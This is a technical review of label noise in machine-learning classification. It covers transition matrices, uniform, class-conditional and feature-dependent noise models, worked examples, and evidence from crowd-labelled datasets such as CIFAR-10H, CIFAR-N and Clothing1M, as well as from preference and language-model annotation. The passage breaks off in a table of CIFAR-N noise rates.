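# Label noise as pointwise uncertainty: how the reliability of labels varies across feature space

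## What a noise rate says and what it leaves out

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in the data used to train a classifier, a machine-learning system that assigns things to classes. Each training example pairs a description of something with the name of its class, such as an X-ray with "fracture" or an email with "spam". People or other programs assign these labels, and both make mistakes. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) lists the common sources as too little information, expert error, disagreement between experts, and data entry errors. It cites an estimate of around five percent for data entry errors alone in real-world databases.

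The usual summary of label noise is a single noise rate, the share of labels that are wrong. A finer description gives each class its own rates, because annotators confuse cats with dogs more often than with aeroplanes. A still finer one lets the rate vary from example to example, so that a sharp photograph and a blurred photograph of the same cat have different chances of a wrong label. This requires estimating a function over every possible input, which is difficult without known correct labels to compare against. The effort is worthwhile only if the variation affects learning, which depends on how the errors change the data used to train the classifier.

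### Two labels and two posteriors

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) uses a medical example that illustrates the terms. A patient's biomarkers are the features, x. Whether the patient actually has cancer is the clean label, Y. The recorded diagnosis is the noisy label, Ỹ, which may still be correct. The learner sees x and Ỹ but never Y, which it has to predict.

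The clean posterior η(x) gives the probability of each clean label Y among cases with features x. With two classes, 0 and 1, η(x) is just the probability that Y = 1. The noisy posterior η̃(x) is defined the same way for the recorded label. The Bayes classifier picks the most probable clean label at every x, which for two classes means class 1 wherever η(x) exceeds one half. No other rule has a lower error, because the most probable label at each x is right most often.

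Even the Bayes classifier makes errors wherever η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. For example, two patients can have identical biomarkers when only one of them has cancer. This is class overlap, and it involves no labelling mistake. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) allows for overlap in the clean data and keeps the word "noise" for an "additional, exogenous uncertainty in the labelling process". Overlap and mistakes both make the label at a given x uncertain, and both affect η̃(x), so the recorded labels alone are not enough to tell them apart.

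The labelling process itself goes into a table, the transition matrix T(x). Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that a case with features x and clean label i ends up with recorded label j:

T_ij(x) = P(Ỹ = j | Y = i, X = x).

Each row sums to one, and the diagonal holds the probabilities that a label survives intact. The noisy posterior follows by counting routes. A case at x has recorded label j if its clean label was some i, which has probability η_i(x), and the process then turned i into j, which has probability T_ij(x). The routes through different i exclude one another, so their probabilities add:

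η̃_j(x) = Σ_i T_ij(x) η_i(x), or, for all classes at once, η̃(x) = T(x)ᵀ η(x).

The superscript ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) write the relation this way in *Label Noise*. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) put the clean label in the columns instead, so they need no transpose. It is worth checking which convention a paper uses before copying its matrix into another paper's formula.

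With two classes the table has only two free entries: ρ₁(x), the rate at which class 1 flips to 0, and ρ₀(x), the rate at which class 0 flips to 1. The formula becomes

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₁(x)) η(x) + ρ₀(x) (1 − η(x)),

which rearranges to η̃(x) = ρ₀(x) + (1 − ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)) η(x). Menon and colleagues prove it with the classes named 1 and −1. In the rearranged form, noise does two things to the posterior: it shifts it by ρ₀ and multiplies it by 1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀. If the two rates at some x add up to exactly one, the multiplier is zero and the recorded label there carries no information about the clean one. Menon and colleagues therefore assume that the sum stays below one at every x. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) has the same condition, with the gloss that the noisy label must stay informative at each x and not merely agree with the truth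 on average.

The noise rate is the average of ρ₁(x) η(x) + ρ₀(x) (1 − η(x)) over all x. Averaging removes information about where in feature space the errors fall, which class they come from and, with more than two classes, which wrong class is given as the label.

### Three noise models

The standard noise models differ in what they allow T to depend on.

Uniform noise has a single parameter ε. Every label survives with probability 1 − ε and otherwise goes to one of the other K − 1 classes, each equally often. Putting this into the general formula gives, as Oyen and colleagues show,

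η̃_k(x) = ε/(K − 1) + (1 − Kε/(K − 1)) η_k(x).

Many papers call this symmetric noise. Learning theorists call it "random classification noise", as Diochnos (2026) does in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*.

Under class-conditional noise, the flip probabilities depend only on the clean label, so a single table T describes the noise in the whole dataset. For K classes, T has K(K − 1) free entries, or 90 for ten classes. De Juan and colleagues still call class-conditional noise the standard assumption and add that it has worked in practice even where the noise may vary between examples.

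Under feature-dependent noise, which most papers call "instance-dependent", T(x) may differ at every point. Menon and colleagues distinguish the general version, in which the flip rate depends on both x and the clean label, from a narrower one, in which both classes flip at the same rate f(x) < 1/2. The narrower version is close to what learning theorists call Massart noise, where the flip probability varies with x but stays below a fixed bound smaller than one half. Diochnos writes this flip probability as η(x), which in this report denotes the clean posterior.

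Each model contains the one before it. Uniform noise is class-conditional noise with equal off-diagonal entries, and class-conditional noise is feature-dependent noise with a constant T(x). *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) uses the most general model, defining T as a function of the instance from the outset. But an unrestricted T(x) is compatible with any clean posterior, because the formula always holds if every row of T(x) equals η̃(x). Learning about η from the recorded labels therefore requires a further assumption, and the class-conditional model is a strong assumption of this kind.

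Three abbreviations from the literature on missing data are often used for these models, but their meanings vary. Frénay and Kabán use "noisy completely at random" (NCAR) for errors independent of everything, "noisy at random" (NAR) for errors that depend only on the clean label, and "noisy not at random" (NNAR) for errors that also depend on the features. Diochnos classifies random feature-dependent noise as NAR and reserves NNAR for errors that an adversary chooses. The term "NAR noise" therefore leaves unclear whether the errors depend on the features.

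### What "orthogonal to the features" means

People sometimes say that label noise is harmless, or at least manageable, when it is "orthogonal to the features". This is a loose way of saying that the noisy label Ỹ is independent of the features X given the clean label Y, which *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) writes as Ỹ ⊥ X | Y. This is the class-conditional model again, P(Ỹ | X, Y) = P(Ỹ | Y).

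The condition after the bar is necessary. Without it, the recorded labels would be independent of the features. Patients with alarming biomarkers and patients with healthy ones would then receive a cancer diagnosis equally often, η̃(x) would be the same everywhere, and nothing could be learned. The uniform model reaches this state at ε = (K − 1)/K, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten. Published notation sometimes omits the condition. Oyen and colleagues introduce uniform noise with a formula in which the recorded label depends on neither the features nor the clean label, although the definition they go on to use keeps a share 1 − ε of the labels correct. In the uniform model, whether an error occurs is independent of both the features and the clean label, and Frénay and Kabán's diagrams represent the error with its own variable.

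Label noise that depends only on the clean label can still make labels less reliable in some parts of feature space than in others. Suppose that class 1 flips 40% of the time and class 0 never does. The share of wrong labels at x is then 0.4 η(x), which is close to zero where class 1 is rare and close to 40% where it is nearly certain, even though T is the same everywhere. Goel and Chen (2021), in *On the Robustness of Monte Carlo Dropout Trained with Noisy Labels*, accordingly count uniform noise as homoscedastic (the uncertainty is constant across inputs) and label-dependent noise as heteroscedastic (it varies with the input). So a cluster of errors in one region does not by itself refute the class-conditional model. To test the model, one has to compare examples of the same clean class, because it assumes they all have the same chance of being mislabeled, whether they are clear or ambiguous.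 Pointwise models drop this assumption.

### Four noise processes with the same rate

A small example shows how much a noise rate leaves undetermined. A population has four equal groups, A to D, and all members of a group have the same feature values. The clean probability of class 1 is 0.02 in A, 0.40 in B, 0.60 in C and 0.98 in D. The Bayes classifier predicts class 0 in A and B and class 1 in C and D. It is right for 98%, 60%, 60% and 98% of the groups' members, so its accuracy is 0.79. No classifier using these features can be more accurate, and the remaining error of 0.21 comes entirely from class overlap.

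Each of four labelling processes gets exactly 20% of this population's labels wrong. The table gives the probability of a recorded 1 in each group under each process. Its last column gives the accuracy, measured against clean labels, of a learner that predicts the more common recorded label in each group. The learner has unlimited data, so chance does not affect its accuracy.

| Labelling process | A | B | C | D | Clean accuracy |
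|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Every label flips at 0.2 | 0.212 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.788 | 0.79 |
| Flips at 0.38 in B and C, at 0.02 in A and D | 0.039 | 0.476 | 0.524 | 0.961 | 0.79 |
| Class 1 flips at 0.4, class 0 never | 0.012 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.588 | 0.74 |
| Flips at 0.8 in D, none elsewhere | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.212 | 0.55 |

Under uniform noise, the binary formula becomes η̃ = 0.2 + 0.6η. For example, group D's probability goes from 0.98 to 0.2 + 0.588 = 0.788. All four probabilities move towards one half but none crosses it, so the learner's predictions match the Bayes classifier's.

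When the errors are concentrated in the two ambiguous groups, B and C, the formula for those groups is η̃ = 0.38 + 0.24η, which moves 0.40 to 0.476 and 0.60 to 0.524. For A and D it is η̃ = 0.02 + 0.96η, which barely changes their values. The average flip rate is (0.02 + 0.38 + 0.38 + 0.02)/4 = 0.2. Again no group crosses one half, though B and C come within 0.024 of it.

When only class 1 labels flip, at a rate of 0.4, η̃ = 0.6η. Half the population belongs to class 1, so the overall noise rate is 0.2. The recorded label is now more likely to be 1 than 0 only where η exceeds 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. In group C, η is 0.60, so the learner predicts 0 there and is right for 40% of the group instead of 60%. Its overall accuracy drops to 0.74. The two flip rates add up to 0.4 everywhere, well below one, so the labels are still informative at every point, yet the decision in C reverses.

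The errors in the last row are all in group D, where the clean labels are most certain. Four fifths of D's labels flip, which is again a fifth of all labels, and the probability of a recorded 1 falls from 0.98 to 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.212. The learner therefore predicts 0 for a group in which 98% belong to class 1. Its accuracy is 0.55, slightly better than chance, even though the labels of A, B and C contain no errors.

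So neither the overall noise rate nor the rate for each class determines accuracy. Averaged over the whole population, the process that concentrates errors in B and C flips each class at a rate of 0.2, exactly as uniform noise does. The process that ruins group D flips class 1 at 0.392 and class 0 at 0.008. An auditor who used a sample of true labels to tabulate errors by class could hardly distinguish this process from one that flips class 1 at 0.4 and never flips class 0, yet accuracy is 0.55 under the first and 0.74 under the second.

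Experiments show the same thing on a larger scale with *CIFAR-10*, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports training on it with one incorrect label for every correct one. Accuracy was 85.35% when each incorrect label was a random wrong class, and 40.72% when the incorrect labels for each class were all the same wrong class. Neither kind of noise depends on the features, and the formula explains why the accuracies differ. For an unambiguous photograph, random flips give the right class a noisy probability of 0.5 and each of the nine others about 0.056. Fixed flips give the right class and one wrong class 0.5 each, so a model that breaks ties arbitrarily will be wrong about half the time.

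Where the errors fall also matters. Oyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial two-dimensional data, varying the location of the label errors but not their number. Accuracy fell most when the flipped labels were on the examples farthest from the boundary between classes, much as in group D. Flipping only 10% or 20% of the labels in this way lowered accuracy significantly.

Two sets of feature-dependent errors can also affect training differently at nearly the same noise rate. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) produced wrong labels by degrading photographs and having a pool of classifiers label the degraded versions. They compared the result with an older benchmark, in which imperfect classifiers label the original photographs. The older benchmark has 47.8% wrong labels, and the new one has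 47.3% when contrast is greatly reduced. Co-Teaching, which trains two networks that pass each other the examples they fit most easily, reached 65.8% accuracy on the older benchmark and 42.8% on the new one. Ordinary training, which takes every label at face value, fell only from 63.3% to 59.1%. Islam and colleagues attribute Co-Teaching's drop to wrong labels concentrated in one class. Low contrast raised the share of "cat" labels by 19 percentage points, and such consistent errors are easy to fit, so Co-Teaching treats them as correct.

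Concentrated errors are not always worse than scattered ones. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, varied where errors fall while keeping their expected number fixed. Each example gets a difficulty score d between 0 and 1, highest where a reference model is least sure, and its label flips with probability ρ + γ(d − d̄), where d̄ is the mean difficulty. Since the deviations from the mean cancel, the average flip rate stays at ρ for any γ. Uy used these labels to compare uncertainty sampling, in which a model asks for labels on the cases it is least sure about, with labelling cases at random. On a breast cancer dataset, errors concentrated on hard cases reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling more than uniform errors did at six of the eight noise rates. On a banknote dataset and a telescope dataset, they did so at none. Uy then raised the uniform rate until uncertainty sampling collected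 about as many wrong labels under either process. On the telescope data, the concentrated errors then did less harm than the uniform ones, by 1.38 points of balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two classes) at a 10% noise rate and 1.89 points at 15%.

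## Why labels are less reliable in some places than in others

Label reliability varies across feature space when the difficulty of labelling is related to the features. Common causes are overlapping classes, inputs that hide the evidence, annotators who make more mistakes on difficult items, and automatic labellers that repeat the same mistake. Each cause produces its own pattern in the transition matrix T(x), and a real dataset can have several causes at once.

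### How each cause shapes T(x)

Class overlap leads to wrong labels when annotators see only the features and have to guess. If a biopsy settles every diagnosis, the labels are all correct and T(x) has ones on its diagonal everywhere. *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (2021) models the guess as a random draw from the clean posterior. Where η(x) = 0.6, the annotator assigns each case to class 1 with probability 0.6, whatever its clean label. Both rows of T(x) are then (1 − η, η), and the chance of a wrong label is 2η(1 − η). That is 0.04 at η = 0.98, 0.48 at η = 0.6 and 0.5 at the boundary. In a simulated dataset, 24% of the labels were wrong, mostly around the boundary.

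This noise leaves the posterior unchanged. The flip rates are ρ₁ = 1 − η and ρ₀ = η, so η̃ = η · η + η · (1 − η) = η, and the recorded labels have the same joint distribution with the features as the clean ones. A recorded label adds no information about the individual patient beyond the biomarkers, so the rates add up to one, the case that Menon and colleagues exclude. An annotator who always picks the likelier class makes fewer mistakes, 40% instead of 48% at η = 0.6, but η̃ is then 1 at that point, and the recorded labels no longer reflect the ambiguity.

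Sometimes an object clearly belongs to one class, but the input doesn't show enough to identify it. Oyen and colleagues give the examples of a blurred image and a cancer patient with contradictory biomarkers. In *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, Gala adds cropping, objects in the way, bad weather and murky water. One of Gala's examples is an ImageNet photo of a building that could be a monastery, church, palace or triumphal arch. As the input gives less evidence of the true class, the annotator's answer depends less on that class, so the rows of T(x) become more alike. For a completely black image, the rows are identical and contain the annotator's default guesses. For a partly blurred image, the probability moves only to classes that are still plausible given the image, so a cat may be labeled a dog but hardly ever a truck.

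Bi (2026), in *Decomposing A Neural Learner*, has a compact formula for this kind of fading. The response at x follows a predictable distribution with probability w(x), and otherwise a fixed distribution r that ignores x. If the predictable part is the clean posterior, this corresponds to

T_ij(x) = w(x) · 1[i = j] + (1 − w(x)) · r_j,

where 1[i = j] is one on the diagonal and zero elsewhere. Bi does not regard the unpredictable responses as mistakes, since a response can be valid and still not follow from the available features.

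Annotators also differ in knowledge and effort. These differences affect labels most on difficult items, so the diagonal of T(x) falls as difficulty rises. Mis-clicks can happen on any item and add roughly the same small error to every T(x). Vague class definitions cause errors even on sharp photographs. Gala points out that ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "projectile" and "missile". For a clear photograph of sunglasses, T(x) has a two-by-two block with entries near one half.

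An automatic labeller with a fixed rule gives the same input the same label every time. Every row of its T(x) has a one in the same column, so for a given x and clean class, the label is either always right or always wrong. Asking five more people about a blurred photograph reveals doubt about its label, but running the program again does not. Similar inputs also tend to get the same wrong label, like the low-contrast photographs that Islam and colleagues' classifiers too often labelled "cat". Human checking only partly removes such errors. Gala cites a study in which ImageNet annotators gave significantly different answers when asked to pick out images of a given class than when asked to choose the right class for an image.

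### Noise that peaks at the boundary

Menon and colleagues formalised the idea that harder cases get worse labels as boundary-consistent noise. It starts from a score s(x), a single number for each example, and lets the flip rates depend on x only through it: ρ₁(x) = f₁(s(x)) and ρ₀(x) = f₀(s(x)). Three conditions apply:

- (a) The score ranks examples in the same order as the clean posterior: if η(x) < η(x′), then s(x) < s(x′).
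- (b) As the score rises, f₁ and f₀ never fall while η ≤ 1/2 and never rise once η ≥ 1/2. Both are therefore highest where the classes are equally likely.
- (c) The difference f₁(z) − f₀(z) never rises with z. This holds automatically when the two functions are the same or when both are constant.

If these conditions hold and the two rates add up to less than one, the noisy posterior ranks examples in the same order as the clean one. Condition (c) is the least intuitive, but Menon and colleagues show that the order can change without it. In the earlier example, the process that concentrates errors in groups B and C meets all three conditions, while the one that ruins the labels in group D violates (b). The process in which class 1 flips at 0.4 and class 0 never does also meets all three, because its rates are constant. It keeps the four groups in order but reverses the decision in C, so a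 correct ranking does not guarantee a correct classification.

In the simplest case a straight line (or a plane, with more features) separates the clean classes perfectly. The score is a weighted sum of the features, s(x) = ⟨w*, x⟩, which is proportional to the signed distance from the separator. The clean label is 1 when s(x) > 0, and both classes flip at a rate g(|s(x)|) that falls with distance. For their experiments on handwritten digits, Menon and colleagues chose

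f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(α|s(x)|)).

With α = 1, the flip rate is 0.5 on the separator, 0.27 at a score of 1 and 0.05 at a score of 3. The role of α is unclear. Under this formula a larger α means fewer flips, but the reported results for one pair of digits have 0.03% of labels flipped at α = 1/8 and about 44% at α = 8. Those results fit a formula with |s(x)|/α in the exponent.

With this choice, the noisy labels follow an ordinary logistic regression curve. On the positive side η is 1, so η̃ = 1 − f = 1/(1 + e^(−αs)). On the negative side η is 0, so η̃ = f, which is the same expression because |s| = −s there. The same curve would arise if the classes overlapped and nobody had made a mistake, which is one reason why overlap and mistakes are hard to tell apart.

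Statisticians had similar ideas much earlier. Peter Lachenbruch studied randomly mislabeled training samples in 1966. In 1974 he studied non-random mislabeling, which in his models depended on an observation's distance from the class means. Du and Cai (2015) worked on the linearly separable case above, and Bootkrajang (2016) developed a similar model from a probabilistic perspective. Menon and colleagues' version does not require the clean classes to be separable or the shape of the flip functions to be known.

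### What happens when many people label the same item

These models are plausible, but they need evidence that people's uncertainty is concentrated on particular items. The best-known evidence for images is CIFAR-10H, a relabelling of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs described in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements from 2,571 online workers. Each worker sorted 200 images, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten labels whose positions changed between workers. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials to check attention, and the researchers removed the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. Each image received 47 to 63 judgements, with an average of 51.

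In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) counted 3,565 images with a unanimous vote and 6,435, or 64%, with at least one dissenter. These counts are weak evidence that some images are harder to label than others, because a uniform error rate could produce them. If every worker made mistakes on 2% of judgements regardless of the image, the chance of 51 identical answers would be 0.98⁵¹, or 35.7%, which is the unanimous share they found. The spread of the votes is better evidence. Singh and Pakrashi measured a mean vote entropy of 0.075, on a scale where 0 is unanimity and 1 is an even split over all ten classes, while uniform 2% mistakes would give at most about 0.043.

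Dissenting annotators also label deer as horses and cats as dogs, a pattern that random slips would not produce. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, found the same confusions, along with confusion between cars and trucks. They also found that vote entropy roughly follows a power law, with most images near consensus and a minority highly contested. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) used an entropy cut-off to select the most ambiguous images, and only 886 passed. Battleday and colleagues compare the effect of the low resolution to removing information, which makes CIFAR-10H largely an example of hidden evidence.

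Annotators probably agree more in CIFAR-10H than in most labelling projects. *CROWDLAB* (2022) calls their agreement unrealistically high for a typical dataset with several annotators, since the images are easy. The votes for an image estimate η̃(x) but not T(x), because nobody recorded which of the 51 judgements were mistakes.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built a comparable dataset for language in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. For most items, the annotator reads a context and decides whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. For the rest, the annotator picks the more likely of two explanations for how one event led to another. The dataset includes every item in the development set for this second task, so the spread of votes reflects the task and not a selection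 of hard cases. The task's histogram of vote entropy is roughly U-shaped, because people nearly all agree on many items and are close to evenly split on many others.

Disagreement was also repeatable. For 200 items from each of the three source datasets, Nie and colleagues collected another 100 labels per item from new people. The two sets of votes differed by 0.04 to 0.07 on a distance scale from 0 to 1, so the doubt comes mostly from the item and not from the people who labeled it. More votes can confirm the doubt about a label or correct the label. Given a person "gliding with a huge parachute", 50 people accepted the statement that the person is falling to safety and 50 chose "neither", which confirmed the doubt. Given a woman wearing headphones on a bench, 93 out of 100 said it does not follow that she is listening to music, which corrected the original dataset's label that it does.

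### Preference labels as graded reliability

Pairwise preferences have a natural measure of difficulty. Developers of language models often show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train on the choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of such comparisons, the better answer wins with probability

P(better answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where Δ is the gap in quality. At a gap of 0.2 the better answer wins 55% of the time, and at a gap of 3 it wins 95% of the time. If the clean label is "the better answer", the flip rate is 1/(1 + e^Δ), which is the linear boundary-consistent model with the quality gap as its score. The separator is the set of pairs whose answers are equally good.

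Some training methods ignore this variation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for noisy preferences that assumes one flip probability ε for every label, and gives 0.05 to 0.2 as the range for most real annotation. Suppose half of the pairs have a gap of 0.2 and the other half a gap of 3. Their flip rates are then about 0.45 and 0.05, so a single ε set to the average of about 0.25 is far off for every pair.

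Other papers model noise that varies from one comparison to another. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) studies judgments of which of two preferences is stronger, and simulates annotators whose answers flip more often when the two are similar in strength. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) treats the Bradley–Terry probabilities as people's real preferences and adds flips from causes such as distraction or tampering, at a rate that depends on the pair of answers. A vote for the worse answer can then be an ordinary part of human preference, whereas it would count as noise if those probabilities were taken to describe annotator error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons,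 are noisy.

### Language models as annotators

Language models now do much of the labelling that people used to do, which raises the question of whether they fail on the same items as people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) took one yes-or-no classification from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text concerns taxes. The three researchers and 13 language models labelled the same 100 texts per study from the same written instructions. The researchers then held out one person at a time, called a text clear if the other two agreed on its label and ambiguous if they did not, and checked how often each model matched the held-out person.

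In the seven studies with the highest agreement among human annotators, the models matched a human annotator's label on 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%. The models also disagreed more with each other on texts where the annotators disagreed. The same was true of 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

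On texts where two people disagree, another person would score 50% on average, because with only two possible labels they always agree with exactly one of the two. The models did better than that, but the 66% is not their accuracy. The experiment shows that the models' doubts concentrate on the same texts as people's, but without clean labels it cannot show that their mistakes do too. In the one study whose instructions the researchers rewrote to be more explicit, human agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which suggests that at least part of the ambiguity was in the instructions. Most of the recent models also improved, though two small ones got worse.

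*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) goes further and assumes that an ambiguous task causes people and language models to make the same systematic errors. It uses the errors of a new pair of human annotators to estimate how many of a model's errors come from the task. The assumption seems reasonable for texts and written instructions, but it does not hold for every automatic labeller. Singh and Pakrashi trained eight image classifiers on single labels, and all eight agreed on 78% of the CIFAR-10H images that people disagreed on. The classifiers' confidence correlated only weakly with human disagreement, at 0.24 to 0.35. Their unanimous answers were nearly always right, but their agreement did little to identify the images that people found ambiguous.

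Language models acting as judges also make errors of their own. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports that they sometimes favour long answers that are factually wrong. A knowledgeable person might find such a comparison easy, so the flip rate depends on length rather than closeness to the boundary.

### Mistakes far from any boundary

Boundary-consistent noise therefore does not cover every kind of feature-dependent error. Suppose someone builds a dataset by web search and fills the class "bird" by searching for "crane". The results include sharp photographs of construction cranes. Anyone could tell that these are not birds, so η(x) is practically 0 for "bird", yet T(x) gives a high probability of flipping "machine" to "bird" for these photographs. This violates condition (b), because the flip rate is high where the clean label is most certain. Such errors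 are likely in datasets like Clothing1M, whose labels come from the text around shopping photographs, and less likely in CIFAR-N, where people labelled each image by looking at it.

Labels can also be unreliable for images that belong to none of the classes. Gala describes a task that asks for "dog or cat" but includes some pictures that show neither. Unless annotators can choose "other", they must give such a picture a wrong label, however clear it is. T(x) has no row for these images because their clean labels are not among the classes.

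One dataset can contain both uncertain and plainly wrong labels. Gala cites a check of 504 images from a dataset of skin conditions, in which a dermatologist judged 69.0% to be clearly diagnostic of the recorded condition, 19.2% to be possibly diagnostic but in need of further tests, and 3.4% to be wrongly labeled. The wrong labels were less common than the uncertain ones, but they can do more damage per label. Oyen and colleagues defined two noise processes that replace a label with the second most probable class. One flips labels mostly where the top two classes are almost equally probable. The other flips them mostly where the most probable class is far ahead, and it did the most harm in their experiments.

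## Testing whether the noise depends on the features

A single table T may describe a particular dataset well enough even when there are good reasons to expect label reliability to vary. The class-conditional model implies that, among examples of the same clean class, the features contain no information about the recorded label. Researchers have tested this by training classifiers to predict the recorded labels and by comparing flip rates between groups of similar examples. Relabeling a few hundred items also allows a direct check.

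### A limit on predicting noisy labels

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, derived a limit on how well any classifier can predict recorded labels under class-conditional noise. Suppose a classifier f learns from part of a noisy dataset and then predicts the recorded labels of m other examples. Its prediction for each of these depends only on the features. Under class-conditional noise, the recorded label is independent of the features given the clean class, so it is also independent of the prediction. For an example of clean class p, the probability that the prediction and the recorded label are both q is therefore a product:

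P(f(X) = q, Ỹ = q | Y = p) = P(f(X) = q | Y = p) · T_pq.

Adding these products over all q gives the classifier's accuracy on class p, measured against the recorded labels. The probabilities P(f(X) = q | Y = p) sum to one, so this accuracy is a weighted average of row p of T and cannot exceed the largest entry in that row. If w_p is the share of examples in class p, averaging over the classes gives

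error ≥ 1 − Σ_p w_p max_q T_pq.

Even a classifier that identified every clean class perfectly could do no better than guess the most common recorded label for each class.

Hoeffding's inequality implies that the error on m independent examples has a probability of at most e^(−2mε²) of falling ε or more below its expected value. If the observed error is ε below the limit, class-conditional noise would produce an error this low with at most that probability.

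### The test on Clothing1M

Chen and colleagues applied the test to Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs in 14 classes. Xiao, Xia and colleagues collected the photographs from shopping websites and took the labels from the sellers' text (*Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, 2015). They kept a photograph only if the text had keywords for exactly one class. They corrected the labels of 72,409 images by hand. Judged against the hand-corrected labels, 61.54% of the sellers' labels were right. Sellers described about 62% of the sweaters as knitwear and only 11% as sweaters.

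Chen and colleagues took T from this comparison and the class shares from about 14,000 of the corrected images, which gave a limit of 38.17%. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 500,000 random images from the noisy million and tested it on the rest. Its error was 16.05%, or 22.12 points below the limit. The paper calls the 16.05% an accuracy but uses it as an error in its formula and argument. The probability is then at most e^(−2 × 500,000 × 0.2212²), which is about 10^−21250.

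The probability is this small mainly because the dataset is so large, but with the same gap, 100 independent images would bring it below one in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the limit is exact, although T and the class shares are estimates. *CleanNet* (2017) counted about 32,000 images in Clothing1M's clean training and validation sets that have both a seller's label and a human one. Recomputing the limit from the rounded percentages and class shares that Xiao and colleagues published gives about 36%. Both limits are far above the observed error of 16%. For class-conditional noise to be consistent with that error, the most common label for each class would have to cover about 84% of its images on average, compared with 62% to 64% in the corrected data. An unrepresentative subset could hardly explain such a difference.

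Repeated photographs are a more plausible problem. Xiao and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the validation and test images from the training data, but they don't describe removing duplicates within the million noisily labeled images. If a seller posted two photographs of one jacket with the same wrong keyword, Chen and colleagues' random split could put one in each half, and the network could learn the wrong label from one photograph and predict it for the other. The test could then reject the class-conditional model even if the seller's mistake had nothing to do with the jacket's appearance.

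Xiao and colleagues did find errors related to appearance. Hoodies that sellers had mislabelled as "windbreaker" or "jacket" often looked alike. They attribute this to sellers' own biases about similar clothes.

### What the test can and cannot detect

The result does not show how the noise depends on the features. Errors could be more common near the boundaries between classes or on clear photographs, or sellers' labelling habits could be predictable from their photographic style.

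An error below the limit means that, for some images, the most common recorded label differs from the usual one for their class. If each class had the same most common recorded label at every x, guessing that label would be the best strategy, and no classifier could beat the limit even if flip rates varied within the class. The further the error falls below the limit, the more of these images there must be. In Clothing1M they must make up at least 22% of the total, assuming that T is right and the images are independent.

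The test can also miss strong feature dependence. In the four-group example, the process that concentrates errors in B and C and the one that ruins the labels in group D both have a limit of 20%, but even the best possible predictor of the recorded labels is wrong about 26% of the time because the classes overlap. The test would therefore not reject the class-conditional model for either process, however much data it used, even though the errors in group D seriously harm a learner. So the test can provide evidence against the class-conditional model, but a failure to reject is very little evidence for it.

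Some tests with similar names check whether the noise is class-conditional or uniform. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and Yang, 2021) does this with a logistic regression and anchor points, which are examples whose clean posterior is known. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (Yang, Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to more flexible models. In both papers T is constant across the features under either hypothesis, so a rejection shows that the classes have different flip rates, not that the noise depends on the features.

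### Flip rates within a class in CIFAR-N

With clean labels for the whole dataset, one can compare flip rates within a class directly. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) made this possible by paying Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the 50,000 training images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They treat the original labels as clean and call the new ones CIFAR-N.

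Three workers independently labelled each image in CIFAR-10N. They were paid $0.03 for every ten images and had two minutes to label them, and the more active workers shared bonuses. In CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image, choosing first among 20 broad groups and then among the four to six classes in the chosen group. Wei and colleagues rejected workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, but did not check answers against the clean labels. CIFAR-10H, by contrast, had attention checks and no time limit. Wei and colleagues put its error rate at about 5%, while single labels in CIFAR-10N are wrong about 18% of the time.

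| Label set | How the label is chosen | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N Random 1, 2 and 3 | One worker's answer | 17.23%, 18.12%, 17.64% |
| CIFAR-10N Aggregate | Majority of three answers, or a random one if all differ | 9.03% |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | A wrong answer if any of the three is wrong | 40.21% |
| CIFAR-100N coarse | One worker's choice among 20 groups | 25.60% |
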